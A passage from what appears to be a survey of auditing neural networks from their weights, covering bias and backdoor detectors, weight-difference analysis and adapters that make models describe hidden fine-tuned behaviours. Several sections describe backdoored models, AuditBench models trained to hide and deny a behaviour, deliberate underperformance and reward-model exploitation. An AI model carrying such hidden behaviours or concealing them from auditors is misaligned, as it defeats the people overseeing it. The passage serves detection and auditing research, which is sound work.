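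In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) did this for a dense four-layer model with 67 million weights, and added a search for the combinations that damage the output most. They split 24 matrices, leaving out the token vectors, into about 10,000 parts, of which the model needed an average of 205 for each token. In separate runs, allowing up to eight times as many parts barely changed the number in use, which is some evidence that the parts reflect the model's structure and not just the method's settings.

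The match with the original model is still imperfect. When random combinations of unneeded parts were switched off, the loss rose from 2.71 to 2.84, a level the original model had reached after about 27% of its training. The output stayed somewhat similar to the original when a search for damaging combinations ran for 20 steps, but had little in common with it after 160. The researchers argue that complete resistance to such a search would not be desirable, but they have not settled how much resistance is enough.

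The decomposition needs training text, and the researchers also used text to work out what each part does, so the method is weight-assisted. Most of the results explain familiar behaviour, such as attending to the previous word or closing brackets. In a proof of concept, the researchers edited the weights by hand to change how the model predicts emotions.

One result may point to a bias that nobody planted. The model continues "The princess lost" with "her" and "The prince lost" with "his". Bushnaq and colleagues searched for the fewest parts of the model that could produce each word, and found six for each. The parts that carried information from "princess" were specific to female contexts. The corresponding parts for "prince" responded in both male and female contexts, though more often in male ones. When the researchers ran the princess sentence using only the six parts from the prince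 sentence, the model predicted "his". They suggest that the model may default to "his" unless something in the sentence contradicts it.

The evidence for this is weak, because it comes from two sentences and a small fraction of the computation. With only the six parts for "princess" active, the model gave "her" a probability of 0.895, higher than the full model's 0.586. But when the researchers also switched on the most damaging combination of other parts, that probability fell below 0.0005. A more complete account of the prediction involved 150 parts, which they did not try to explain in full. Running the whole model on many sentences that leave a person's gender open would test more directly whether it defaults to "his".

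## Scores and detectors computed from weights

Explaining one small circuit can take a researcher a day and still leaves much of the network unexplained. An auditor with many models to check might accept a less detailed result, such as a score indicating how well a model was trained or a verdict on whether its training data were biased. Some methods calculate this result with a fixed formula. Others train a detector on thousands of models whose properties are already known.

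### A power law in the weight matrices

WeightWatcher, a free tool based on research by Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney, scores each layer using only its weight matrix $W$. It calculates the eigenvalues $\lambda$ of $W^\top W$, which measure how strongly the layer amplifies different patterns of inputs. If the weights are independent random numbers, the eigenvalues stay within a limited range. Training usually pushes some of them far above it, and in many trained networks the density of the largest eigenvalues roughly follows a power law:

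$$\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}$$

The exponent $\alpha$ describes how quickly eigenvalues become rarer as their size increases. A quarter as many eigenvalues exceed 20 as exceed 10 if $\alpha$ is 3, and one thirty-second as many if it is 6.

As a rule of thumb, WeightWatcher treats a layer with an exponent between 2 and 6 as well trained. An exponent above 6 is a sign of under-training, because the layer has few strong patterns and still resembles a random matrix. An exponent below 2 is a sign of over-training, in which a few patterns dominate and may reflect accidental details of the data.

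Reordering neurons does not affect the exponent, because it leaves the eigenvalues unchanged. Multiplying the whole matrix by ten makes every eigenvalue a hundred times larger but does not change the exponent either. However, rescaling a single neuron's incoming and outgoing weights can change the exponent even when the network's output stays the same.

Martin, Peng and Mahoney (2021), in *Predicting trends in the quality of state-of-the-art neural networks*, tested such scores on hundreds of published models. Scores based on the overall size of the weights correlated well with the reported accuracy of well-trained models, but often failed to distinguish well-trained models from poorly trained ones. Scores based on the power law were better in both respects.

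The exponent is less reliable for comparing models with different architectures. In *Post-mortem on a deep learning contest* (2021), Martin and Mahoney found that it ranked networks well when they had the same number of layers and differed only in their training settings, but could rank them poorly when networks of different depths were pooled. *Eigenspectrum Analysis of Neural Networks without Aspect Ratio Bias* (2025) points out that the estimated exponent also depends on how many rows a matrix has relative to its columns, so two layers may get different scores because of their shapes rather than their training.

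The exponent may be most useful for tracking a single network during training. In *Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025), Prakash and Martin trained a small network on 1,000 images of digits for far longer than usual. The network first fitted the training images and only much later became accurate on new ones, a delay known as grokking. With further training, accuracy on new images collapsed while accuracy on the training images stayed perfect. Exponents below 2 marked this last phase, which other measures of grokking did not detect. The training mistake was clearly visible in the weights, but the network was tiny and one of the researchers had developed the score.

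Even a perfectly accurate score of this kind would not reveal most dataset biases. A network that relies on a hospital tag may have learned its task efficiently, in which case the exponent would not indicate a flaw in its training.

### Recovering the training settings

A fixed formula measures only what its inventors thought of. The alternative is to train many networks under known conditions, then train another model, a *meta-classifier*, to recognise those conditions from the weights. Eilertsen, Jönsson and colleagues (2020) did this with 16,000 image classifiers in *Classifying the classifier*. They randomly chose each network's settings, including which of five datasets it was trained on, how its initial weights were set, and its optimiser (the variant of gradient descent used). They saved each network's weights at 20 points during training, giving 320,000 snapshots.

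Their simplest meta-classifiers were linear and used 480 summary statistics instead of individual weights. These were the mean, variance, skewness and five percentiles for each type of weight in each layer, and the same statistics for the differences between neighbouring weights. A more complex meta-classifier was a neural network that took all 92,868 weights as input. It predicted five of the six settings tested with fairly high accuracy and had difficulty only with the number of examples per training step. The linear version was nearly as accurate on several settings, including the dataset and the optimiser.

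The linear version also gave some idea of where the traces are. It identified the dataset mainly from the filters in the first layer, the small grids of weights that detect edges and colours. This makes sense because photos and handwritten digits have different kinds of edges. Information about the optimiser was mostly in the constants that the early layers add to their sums.

Eilertsen and colleagues then gave their meta-classifiers only 5,000 consecutive weights from a random place in the network, about 5% of the total on average. They could still recognise most settings. The initial weights left the strongest trace, even at the end of training, and the optimiser was also generally easier to recognise than the dataset. This is discouraging for finding faults in the data, because these stronger traces vary for reasons unrelated to bias. The five datasets were also very different, and telling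 digits from photos of animals is presumably much easier than telling a balanced set of faces from an unbalanced one.

Recovering a training setting can still expose a fault in the training procedure. For example, a hospital may promise that it trained a model with *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one patient's record can affect the result. The usual method caps the size of each example's gradient and adds random noise at every training step. If the hospital forgot to switch this on, the model would work normally, and probably better, since the noise tends to reduce accuracy.

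*Can We Infer the Presence of Differential Privacy* (Jiménez López, Rodríguez-Barroso and colleagues, 2023) trained 160,000 small image classifiers, half of them with differential privacy. It summarised each layer by the mean, standard deviation and five percentiles of its weights. A meta-classifier that used the summaries of all layers detected private training with at least 99.5% accuracy on new models with the same architecture and dataset. One that used only the models' accuracy and loss was 70% to 88% accurate.

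The meta-classifiers were less accurate on models that differed from those they were trained on. For networks with one hidden layer, accuracy was between 88% and 99.6% when the test models were trained on a different dataset. When meta-classifiers trained on these networks were tested on convolutional networks, a type of image network with a different layout, accuracy was between 71% and 85%. Guessing would give 50%, so part of the trace carries over.

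Jiménez López and colleagues suggest that third parties could use the method to certify that a model is private. That seems too strong, because the strength of the guarantee depends on the amount of noise, and the meta-classifier gives only a yes or no. The private models in their study were also limited to those with reasonably strong guarantees. A developer who added too little noise to protect anyone might therefore still pass.

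### Inferring the make-up of the training set

Researchers first studied *property inference*, which means recovering facts about a training dataset as a whole, as a privacy attack. For example, a competitor might want to know which accents were in the recordings used to train a company's published speech recogniser, even without being able to recover any single recording. Eilertsen and colleagues describe early work by Ateniese and colleagues, who trained sets of models on data with different characteristics and used these models to train a meta-classifier. They then applied the meta-classifier to a target model whose training data were secret. Their models were older and simpler types than neural networks.

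Neural networks are harder because the order of neurons within a layer does not matter (permutation symmetry), and a meta-classifier that reads the weights as a plain list has to learn this from examples. Ganju, Wang and colleagues (2018) tried two ways to avoid this in *Property Inference Attacks on Fully Connected Neural Networks using Permutation Invariant Representations*.

The first is to sort the neurons of each layer by the sum of their incoming weights. In the two-neuron network described earlier, neuron A has incoming weights of 1 and 0, and neuron B has 0 and 3. The sums are 1 and 3, so A comes first, whatever order the file uses. Sorting is simple, but rescaling a neuron can change the order without changing the network's output. If A is rescaled so that its incoming weights are ten times larger, its sum becomes 10 and it moves behind B.

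The second way treats a layer as a set. The meta-classifier applies the same function to every neuron and adds up the results, so the neurons' order doesn't affect the total. For example, if the function multiplies a neuron's weight on the hospital tag by its outgoing weight, the result is 0 × 2 = 0 for A and 3 × 1 = 3 for B, and the total is 3 in either order. In practice, the meta-classifier learns the function from examples.

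With these techniques, Ganju and colleagues could infer properties such as whether the training data contained an unusually high proportion of women. Both techniques worked better than a plain list of weights. An auditor could use the same attack to find an imbalance that the developer has not disclosed, but would first have to suspect a particular imbalance and have enough similar data to train networks with and without it.

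### IFBiD

Serna and colleagues built IFBiD ("inference-free bias detection"), a meta-classifier specifically for finding bias. They avoided using inputs because test images can mislead. In their example, a gender classifier assigns probabilities of 0.99 and 0.87 to photos of two men from different ethnic groups. A second test shows that the difference comes from a pair of glasses, though it could be mistaken for ethnic bias.

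Their first experiment used pictures of handwritten digits. The researchers gave each digit its own colour and coloured every training image with a random variation on its digit's colour. If the variation is small, the colour almost identifies the digit, and a network can learn to use it as a shortcut. The researchers used four amounts of variation to create four levels of bias, and trained 12,000 networks at each level, all with the same architecture and about 50,000 weights each.

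Every network was more than 99% accurate on its own training images. The table shows the average accuracy on digits with random colours.

| Level of bias | Variance of the colours | Accuracy on randomly coloured digits |
|---|---|---|
| Very low | 0.05 | 84.2% |
| Low | 0.04 | 74.6% |
| High | 0.03 | 61.0% |
| Very high | 0.02 | 44.5% |

The networks therefore depended on colour, to different degrees. The researchers trained detectors on 40,000 of the networks and tested them on the other 8,000. The test networks had learned from a separate half of the digit images, so a detector could not succeed by recognising traces of particular images.

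The best detector distinguished very high from very low bias with more than 99% accuracy. About 100 training networks were enough to reach roughly 90%. Accuracy was lower for identifying which of the four levels a network belonged to, at just over 70% compared with 25% for guessing, but it was still rising as the researchers added training networks.

The second experiment used 36,000 networks that classified faces as male or female. The researchers used each network's training photos to bias it towards one of three groups, which they call Asian, Black and Caucasian. On average, the networks were about 89% accurate for the group they favoured and 80% to 83% for the other two. This accuracy gap is much smaller than in the digit experiment, and skin colour is only one of many features that vary between the groups. The detector identified the right group for 83% of the test networks.

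Two other methods did far worse than IFBiD. A standard classifier trained on the raw list of weights correctly identified 71% of the networks biased towards Asian faces, but 30% or fewer of the others. InsideBias, an earlier method by members of the same group that measures activations on a few test photos, identified 86% of the networks biased towards Black faces, but only 23% and 3% of the other two kinds. The comparison somewhat favours IFBiD, because InsideBias used 60 photos while IFBiD was trained on 30,000 labelled networks.

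The detector's design probably helped as well. It has a separate part for each layer, which applies the same calculation to every filter and keeps only the strongest response, so the order of the filters within that layer does not matter. Inside each filter, though, the weights still follow the order of the previous layer's neurons, which differs between networks. The first layer doesn't have this problem because its inputs are always red, green and blue. That may be one reason a colour bias was so easy to find.

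The 99% figure measures how well the detector tells known biases apart, not how likely it is to notice a bias in an unknown model. None of the digit networks was free of bias. Even the "very low" ones lost about 15 percentage points of accuracy when the colours no longer matched the digits. In the face experiment, every network favoured one of three groups and the detector had to choose one, so it would name a group even if given a fair network. The experiments show that known biases leave different traces, which is important, but they don't show that the detector can tell a biased model from a fair one.

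### Why a detector needs thousands of similar models

IFBiD only works on networks with the same architecture as those it was trained on. Each part of the detector takes a layer of a specific size as input, and a network with an extra layer would not fit.

The detector needs so many networks mainly because training runs differ by chance. *Model Zoos* (Schürholt, Taskiran and colleagues, 2022) provides 27 collections of networks for this kind of research, with 50,360 networks in total. In one collection, all the networks were trained on the same digits with the same settings, and only the random numbers used in training differed. Their accuracy averages 91.1%, with a standard deviation of only 0.9 points. But the average cosine between the weights of two networks is only about 0.23, so their weight vectors point in very different directions. A detector trained on one biased and one fair network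 could not distinguish the differences caused by the bias from those caused by chance.

The detector also needs labels, and the only dependable way to get them is to create the biases on purpose. For the face experiment, this required photos labelled by gender and ethnicity. Once finished, the detector analyses a model from its weights alone, without any images. But building it takes a lot of data, and its designers must decide in advance which biases to include, because a detector trained on colour shortcuts can't be expected to recognise a hospital tag.

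Artificial biases may also differ from natural ones in unintended ways. Serna and colleagues warn that hidden factors could have affected the training of their biased models. For instance, if the photos of one group were slightly sharper, the detector might learn to recognise networks trained on sharp photos rather than the bias itself. It would then fail on biased networks trained on photos of a different quality.

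The compute required rises steeply with the size of the models. The face classifiers had about 100,000 weights each, so training 36,000 of them was feasible. The largest networks in the collections of Schürholt and colleagues have about 11 million weights, which is tiny compared with a current language model. Training thousands of large language models from scratch to check one would be infeasible.

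### Detectors for planted backdoors

Backdoors suit this approach better than dataset biases do, because the labels are clearer. A researcher who plants a backdoor knows it is there, and can train an otherwise similar model without one. The American research agency IARPA funded TrojAI, a programme in which teams competed to build backdoor detectors. In each round, the teams received models with and without backdoors to learn from. The National Institute of Standards and Technology then tested their detectors on models the teams had not seen.

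Huster, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Solving Trojan Detection Competitions with Linear Weight Classification*, trained a linear classifier to detect trojans from a model's weights, whereas many detectors run the model and search for an input that acts as a trigger. Before training, they selected the most useful weights and put them on a common scale. They also subtracted the weights of a reference model and aligned the neurons of different models. After this preparation, the classifier worked very well on many existing benchmarks, though its performance varied between them.

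This is good evidence that backdoors leave traces in weights and that simple methods can sometimes detect them. But a competition like this mostly tests detectors on new examples of familiar types of model, because the teams know the architectures and the hidden models come from the same process as the ones they practised on. An attacker outside the competition can choose any architecture, trigger and training procedure. Even for familiar models, an alarm is more likely to be false when backdoors are rare.

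### Larger models and unfamiliar families

Researchers can fine-tune one published model thousands of times, which takes far less compute than training thousands of large models from scratch. The traces are also easier to find, because the fine-tuned models all start from the same weights. *Learning on Model Weights using Tree Experts* (Horwitz, Cavia and colleagues, 2024) calls such a family of models a *model tree*.

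They measured the advantage with two sets of 500 small image classifiers. Each classifier learned to recognise 25 kinds of object, chosen at random from 50. In the first set, all the classifiers started from the same network, which had been trained for one pass through images of other objects. In the second set, each started from its own random weights. A linear meta-classifier then predicted which of the 50 kinds each network had learned. It was 84.4% accurate for the first set and 50.2% for the second, compared with 50% for random guessing.

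A brief shared start was thus enough to make the traces readable, and without it the linear method learned nothing useful. When Horwitz and colleagues added networks from other families, with three other starting points, to the meta-classifier's training set, its accuracy on the original family fell from 84.4% to between 69% and 75%. A separate meta-classifier for each family worked better.

They then fine-tuned 4,000 larger image classifiers from four published networks. Each classifier learned 50 out of 100 kinds of object, so each kind made up only 2% of its fine-tuning data. Their method, ProbeX, multiplies a single layer's weight matrix by a set of learned vectors and combines the results into a prediction. The table compares it with a linear classifier that uses all the layer's weights and with a method that uses only simple statistics, such as means and percentiles. ViT, MAE and DINO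 are image transformers that differ in their earlier training. Guessing would again give 50%.

| Published network | Simple statistics | Linear classifier | ProbeX |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 63.1% | 71.3% | 84.2% |
| ViT | 52.2% | 66.3% | 88.5% |
| MAE | 50.2% | 66.6% | 76.5% |
| DINO | 51.1% | 61.4% | 70.5% |

Simple statistics were almost useless for the three transformers, although similar statistics had been enough to detect private training. Private training adds noise at every step, which changes the distribution of the weights. Learning to recognise otters instead of beavers probably changes which weights are large without affecting the distribution much. A method that works for faults in the training procedure therefore may not work for gaps in the data.

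ProbeX did better, but an auditor can still expect many errors. At 88.5% accuracy, about 11 of the 100 answers for each model are wrong, and at 70.5% about 30 are.

The results were better when the fine-tuning data contained only one kind of thing. Horwitz and colleagues also fine-tuned 10,000 versions of Stable Diffusion, which generates images from text, each on five to ten pictures of a single category, often a breed of animal. ProbeX learned to match the weight differences to the category's name. It could then identify categories that were not in its training data, with 89.8% accuracy when there were 30 to choose from and 50.5% when there were 150. The detector therefore doesn't have to be trained on every possible answer, but a version of Stable Diffusion fine-tuned on a single breed is an extreme case of unbalanced data.

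The researchers argue that working within families is practical because so many public models are related. They examined about 250,000 models on Hugging Face, the largest site for sharing them, and found that 20 families accounted for half. ProbeX cannot be used on a model from a family it has not been trained on, but training it on a new family takes less than ten minutes. The training requires a set of correctly labelled fine-tuned models from that family.

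Comparing models fine-tuned from the same published model only reveals what happened during fine-tuning. A bias in the published model's training data would affect all of its descendants, so a detector given only these descendants would have no unbiased model for comparison. Large language models get most of their data during this original training, which nobody can afford to repeat thousands of times.

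In a 2026 survey, Han and colleagues find that researchers have tested most methods for learning from weights on small or medium-sized networks. Studies of larger models have usually examined only some of the weights or used models that were not fully trained. The survey also lists finding a method that works across very different architectures as an open problem.

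## Comparing a model's weights before and after fine-tuning

Horwitz and colleagues had to train their detectors on many fine-tuned models to learn how a given kind of fine-tuning changes the weights. An auditor who also has the starting weights can begin more simply, by subtracting them from the fine-tuned weights.

Subtracting a published model's weights from those of a fine-tuned copy cancels everything the two share from the original training. The result, the *weight difference*, contains only the changes fine-tuning made. Permutation symmetry causes little trouble here because fine-tuning normally leaves the neurons in their original order, so each weight can be compared with its own earlier value.

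Many developers fine-tune with *low-rank adaptation* (LoRA), which keeps the starting weights fixed and learns the change to each weight matrix as a product of two thin matrices, $\Delta W = BA$. If the full matrix has 4,096 rows and columns and the thin ones are 16 numbers wide, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers instead of 16.8 million. Developers share these numbers as a small file called an adapter, which stores the weight difference in compressed form.

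### The main directions of a change

*Singular value decomposition* splits a matrix into the same kind of parts as parameter decomposition, each with one input direction and one output direction. Unlike in parameter decomposition, the input directions must be at right angles to each other, and so must the output directions, which usually leaves only one possible split. The strength of each part is called its singular value.

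Suppose fine-tuning changes a small matrix as follows:

$$\begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 3 \end{pmatrix} \rightarrow \begin{pmatrix} 3 & 1.9 \\ 0.1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0.9 \\ -0.9 & -1 \end{pmatrix}$$

All four weights changed by similar amounts, so no single one stands out. But the input (1, 1) now produces an output that differs by (1.9, −1.9), while the output for (1, −1) differs by only (0.1, 0.1). These inputs are the two singular directions, and the decomposition is

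$$\Delta W = \begin{pmatrix} 0.95 & 0.95 \\ -0.95 & -0.95 \end{pmatrix} + \begin{pmatrix} 0.05 & -0.05 \\ 0.05 & -0.05 \end{pmatrix}$$

with singular values of 1.9 and 0.1. Squaring the weights in each part and adding them up shows that the first part carries 99.7% of the change. Fine-tuning mostly taught this matrix to respond differently when both inputs are high together.

A LoRA adapter of rank 16 can change a matrix in at most 16 directions. *Discovering Undisclosed Concepts in LoRA Adapters for Diffusion-Based AIGC Models* (2026) notes that the adapter has no effect on an input at right angles to all of them. Doubling $B$ and halving $A$ gives the same product, and the decomposition also removes this ambiguity. *W2T* (Han, Neri and colleagues, 2026) uses it to put adapters into a standard form, then predicts from the weights alone what kind of adapter each one is and how well it performs.

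### Watching the changed directions for backdoors

Zhong and Raghunathan (2025), in *Watch the Weights*, used the main directions of the weight change to detect backdoors. They took two matrices from each layer, subtracted the starting weights and kept the 20 strongest output directions of each difference, which gives 1,280 directions for a 32-layer model. Up to this point, the method uses only the weights.

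Zhong and Raghunathan then ran the model on ordinary conversations, calculated the cosine similarity between each token's activations and each direction, and recorded the highest and lowest values for each direction. They flagged any new prompt that produced a value outside one of these ranges. A prompt that triggers a backdoor should push the activations along a direction that ordinary conversations rarely use.

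False alarms become rarer as the model processes more conversations. Among $n$ prompts of the same kind, the latest has about a $1/n$ chance of setting a new maximum on a given direction, and the same chance of setting a new minimum. With $t$ directions, the false-alarm rate is therefore at most about $2t/n$. For 1,280 directions, this bound falls to 1% after 256,000 prompts.

They tested 13 models with backdoors that made them answer harmful requests. For nine of the models, the method flagged every response to a prompt with the trigger, and for a tenth it flagged 99%. For the other three it flagged between 44% and 75%. It wrongly flagged at most 1.2% of ordinary conversations. One of the three weaker results was probably lower because the trigger words included "2024" and "OpenAI", which are common in ordinary conversations and had already widened the normal ranges.

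The method also worked on models whose developers had tried to make them forget a subject, such as Harry Potter or dangerous biology. It flagged between 36% and 95% of responses to questions about that subject, with a false-positive rate of at most 1.8%.

### What the directions suggest about fine-tuning data

Zhong and Raghunathan also looked for traces of undisclosed fine-tuning data in three open-weight chat models: OLMo 7B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. They ran each model on a million chat transcripts and collected those with the most extreme cosines. All three models reacted strongly to attempts to get around their safety rules, as one would expect after safety training. They also reacted to narrower topics: OLMo and Qwen to requests for prompts for the image generator Midjourney, OLMo and Llama to marketing strategy, Llama to equations, and Qwen to Chinese political ideology.

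OLMo's developers publish its fine-tuning data, so Zhong and Raghunathan could check the findings for that model. They traced the unexpected subjects to ShareGPT, a collection of conversations that users had shared. The word "Midjourney" appears in 1.6% of OLMo's extreme transcripts but only 0.1% of its fine-tuning data. A subject's prominence in the directions is therefore a poor guide to how common it is in the data.

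The findings for Qwen and Llama are less certain because their data are secret. The evidence for Chinese ideology is especially weak, because the Chinese word for "socialism" appears in 15 of Qwen's extreme transcripts but also in 11 of OLMo's and 10 of Llama's. The method also cannot reveal a subject that is missing from the million transcripts.

Ideally, an auditor would name the directions without running the model, for example by comparing each direction with the output vectors of all the tokens and listing the closest words. *From LoRA to Language* (2026) tried this on adapters trained to play a text game. For every adapter, most of the game's command words came first on at least one list. With so many layers and directions to search, an auditor can find almost any expected word somewhere, so finding it is weak evidence about a particular adapter.

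### Keeping only the strongest direction

A 2026 experiment used the decomposition to change the models being audited. It used AuditBench, a set of 56 fine-tuned language models that each have one known hidden behaviour, such as giving only positive feedback to certain people, and have been trained not to admit it. In most of the weight differences, one direction was much stronger than the rest. The researchers guessed that this direction carried the hidden behaviour and that the weaker ones carried the training not to admit it. They kept only the strongest direction in each matrix of the difference, added the result to the starting model and asked the resulting model 15 general questions about its habits. GPT-5 read the answers and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour.

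The results depended on how the models had learned the behaviour. When they had learned it from synthetic documents describing it, one of the ten guesses was right in 85–98% of cases. When they had learned it from chat transcripts demonstrating it, the figure was 18–38%, no better than ordinary questioning.

The most likely explanation is that removing the denial cannot make a model describe behaviour it never learned to describe. Before the training to deny, the models taught from documents admitted their behaviour 59% of the time, compared with 10.5% for the models taught from transcripts. The changes in the transcript-taught models were also less concentrated in one direction, so removing the denial may have separated it less cleanly from the behaviour. Neither explanation has been tested directly. When an auditor does not know how a model was fine-tuned, the lack of a confession reveals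 very little, although a confession is still informative.

Testing models that have one hidden behaviour each also favours the method. The researchers tried it on a model with 52 habits that exploited flaws in its reward model, a program that scores answers during training. GPT-5 identified none of the habits with one direction left, but it identified three when two or three directions were left.

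### Training a model to describe its own changes

Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, trained an adapter that makes a fine-tuned model report what it has learned. They first fine-tuned 4,760 versions of the same model, each to mention one topic, such as basketball, only when the prompt began with a secret code. They then trained a single adapter on 4,660 of these versions. At each step, they added the adapter to one version, asked "What topic have you been trained on?" and adjusted only the adapter to make the right answer more probable.

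A language model graded the answers for the 100 held-out versions from 1 to 5. Qwen3-4B averaged 4.76 with the adapter and 1.21 without it. When another language model guessed the topic from answers to 20 ordinary questions, it scored 1.38, because the topic hardly ever came up without the code. The adapter did almost as well with a kind of trigger that was not used in its training.

A second adapter learned to recover the headline behind a set of news stories and scored 4.22. But when each adapter was tested on the other's task, the scores fell to 1.25 and 1.22, about the same as asking without an adapter. Goel and colleagues also trained an adapter to report the secret codes, but it got 0 out of 100 right for each of five models. They suggest that a model can recognise a code without containing an easy way to work out the code from the behaviour.

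These adapters are weight-assisted, because the fine-tuned model must run to answer. Goel and colleagues leave open whether the adapter responds mainly to the changed weights or to the activations they produce.

In *WaXup*, Boëlle, Dixon and Ramé (2026) found that the method also loses accuracy when the tested models were fine-tuned with different settings. Part of the problem is that the adapter quickly memorises its training models, so they create more by averaging the weights of existing ones. For example, averaging a model trained on chess with one trained on cooking produces a model that does some of both, and the adapter learns to name both subjects. This raised the rate of correct descriptions on AuditBench by 4.7 percentage points. On models fine-tuned for real language tasks, such as translating from Gujarati to Marathi, it raised the average grade from about 3.9 to 4.2 in one setting.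 However, the adapter's training had included the description of every test task, so that test measured recognition of known tasks.

### A wider range of behaviours

*Introspection Adapters* (Shenoy, Yang and colleagues, 2026) used a larger model, with 70 billion weights, and fine-tuned versions of it from up to eight categories, including backdoors, harmless quirks and harmful advice. It also added a second training stage that favours accurate reports over invented ones. On AuditBench, an automated investigator found the hidden behaviour 59% of the time with the adapter and 53% with the next-best tool.

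Training on more categories of behaviour improved the results. In tests on a smaller model, adapters trained on one category correctly described 20.5% of new behaviours from the training categories, while an adapter trained on seven described 64.4%. On AuditBench, whose models differ more from the training examples, the figure rose from 1.9% with one category to 10.0% with five and then stopped improving.

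The model with 52 habits described 16 of them with the adapter and 2 without it. Its answers never mentioned the habits' common purpose, which was to get high scores from the reward model.

The adapters also produce reports of behaviours that the models don't have. Shenoy and colleagues tested two models that deliberately underperform, and 33.0% of the reports mentioned deliberate underperformance or something similar. But so did 15.8% of the reports from comparable models that do not underperform. An auditor would need to compare these rates across many reports rather than rely on a single one.

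### Side effects that nobody planted

In all these experiments, the researchers chose a behaviour, trained it into a model and checked whether the adapter could report it. Ordinary fine-tuning can also have unintended effects. For example, a model fine-tuned on customer-service conversations may become more willing to answer dangerous requests.

In *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning*, Yoshida, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and colleagues (2026) studied such effects in 213 adapters that other people had published on Hugging Face. They ran each fine-tuned model and its starting model on 1,523 safety prompts to see whether fine-tuning had made the model safer, riskier or neither in 13 categories, such as fraud and cyberattacks. They then trained describers to report the change. One had the standard design, and another received fine-tuning's contribution separately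 from the starting model's.

The table shows how often each method gave the right direction of change for models based on Qwen3-14B. The first column of figures shows the result of always giving the most common answer in the training data. The classifier is a simple one that reads the model's activations.

| New in the test | Most common answer | Classifier | Standard describer | Redesigned describer |
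|---|---|---|---|---|
| Models | 64.6% | 66.4% | 71.6% | 72.6% |
| Categories | 43.7% | 64.8% | 62.1% | 66.9% |
| Models and categories | 48.4% | 45.0% | 47.0% | 56.3% |

The last row comes closest to an audit for an unexpected problem in an unfamiliar model. There, the standard describer did slightly worse than always giving the same answer. The redesigned one did better, but for models based on Gemma 3 it scored only 51.9%, against 51.0% for the constant answer. Unlike a classifier, the describers can also write a report of what changed, but for now, running the safety prompts is a much more reliable way to learn whether a model has become riskier.

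### Reading the difference without running the model

*LoRAcles* (2026) describes language models that take an adapter's weights as input and answer questions about them. The method analyses the fine-tuned model's weights without running that model. According to its page, one version, *LoRAcle*, first compresses the weight difference into a set of directions, which the reading model receives in place of words.

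The training data are easy to produce because nobody has to invent behaviours. The researchers fine-tune adapters on small sets of ordinary documents, then train the reader to answer questions about the documents from the adapters' weights. Accuracy kept rising as the number of adapters grew to 100,000. The paper claims the best results so far on AuditBench and some success in describing triggers that depend on a prompt's meaning. It also reports that the readers produce false findings and detect only the most prominent changes, which limits their use to narrow fine-tuning.

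A reader can answer fluently without using the weights. *loracle-olmo3-32b-v3 (injection gain α=2)* reports that a reader built on OLMo 3 could not distinguish between adapters at the usual signal strength. Strengthening the signal fixed this. Deliberately giving a reader the wrong adapter is a useful check, because its answers should change if it is using the weights.

### Weight directions for unwanted traits

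An auditor worried about a trait such as flattery can build a weight direction for it and check whether training moves a model's weights in that direction. To build the direction, the auditor fine-tunes two copies of the same model, one on answers that show the trait and one on answers that show its opposite, then subtracts the second copy's weights from the first's.

Suppose a model has two weights. Training one copy on flattering answers changes them by (4, 3), and training another on blunt answers changes them by (4, −3). The first weight changed by 4 in both copies, perhaps because both sets of answers were short. Subtracting the second change from the first removes this shared part and leaves (0, 6). If a later training run changes the weights by (1, 2), that change has a cosine similarity of 0.89 with (0, 6), a sign that the model may be becoming more flattering. A change of (2, 0)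 has a cosine similarity of 0.

Researchers tested this on *emergent misalignment*, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples makes a model behave badly in general. They built a direction for "evil" answers and computed its cosine similarity with the weight differences of two groups of models, one fine-tuned on data known to cause emergent misalignment and the other on harmless data. With a few exceptions, they could distinguish the two groups by this similarity, without needing a prompt that made a model misbehave.

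Once developers have the direction, they need only the weights to check a training run, so they could repeat the check throughout training. But someone has to choose the trait in advance and write examples of it, and the direction may capture only the kinds of bad behaviour that people can already recognise. The check also gives only a single number of uncertain reliability, which might justify further tests but hardly justifies stopping training.

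### Deliberate concealment and inherited flaws

None of these methods has been shown to work against a trainer who knows about them and wants to hide something. Zhong and Raghunathan state that their method is not robust to such an adversary. The AuditBench models were trained not to admit their behaviour when questioned, but they were not trained to make their weight differences look harmless.

Even when everyone is honest, the weight difference cannot reveal flaws that were already in the starting model. Detectors trained within one model family have the same limit. Suppose a hospital downloads a classifier that already gives a weight of 4.39 to another hospital's tag, and fine-tunes it on scans without tags. The tag's weight stays at 4.39, so the difference for that weight is zero and doesn't show the flaw.

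The method also needs the starting weights, which developers do not always publish. Zhong and Raghunathan tried decomposing the finished weights instead. This detected every backdoor prompt for some models, but was close to chance for others. Shenoy and colleagues tested whether an adapter can report behaviours that were already in the starting model. It reported two such behaviours in 8% and 10% of its answers, compared with 22% and 26% when fine-tuning had introduced them. *Weight Oracles* (Kabra, Venhoff and Schroeder de Witt, 2026) does not need a starting model, but the networks it examines have only about 2,000 weights.

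## Recovering the training data from the weights

A flaw such as the hospital tag would be easier to notice in the training data than in a weight difference. If auditors could recover the training examples from the weights, they could check the examples for tags, missing groups or wrong labels without first suspecting a particular flaw. Researchers have partly managed this for small image classifiers. For language models, they have so far found substitutes for the training data and estimates of its make-up.

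### An equation for the finished weights

Every training example contributes to the final weights, but the contributions can't be separated using the final weights alone, because each one also depended on the weights at that point in training. In some networks, however, the final weights come to satisfy a simpler equation. *Reconstructing Training Data from Trained Neural Networks* (Haim, Yehudai and colleagues, 2022) used this equation to recover training images.

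Their networks sort images into two classes, labelled 1 and −1, according to whether a score $\Phi(\theta; x)$ is positive or negative. If training continues for long enough after the network has classified every example correctly, the weights $\theta$ approach a solution of

$$\theta = \sum_i \lambda_i\, y_i\, \nabla_\theta \Phi(\theta; x_i)$$

where $x_i$ is a training image, $y_i$ its label, and $\nabla_\theta \Phi$ the gradient of its score. The number $\lambda_i$ measures how much the image matters. It is never negative, and it is zero unless the image is on the *margin*, meaning that no other training image has a score closer to zero.

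Only these images matter because an example's effect on the weights shrinks quickly as its score improves. With the usual loss, the remaining error is about 0.0067 for a score of 5 on the correct side and 0.000045 for a score of 10, roughly 150 times less. Further training raises all the scores and widens this gap. Eventually, the lowest-scoring examples contribute almost everything, and their contributions become larger than the starting weights.

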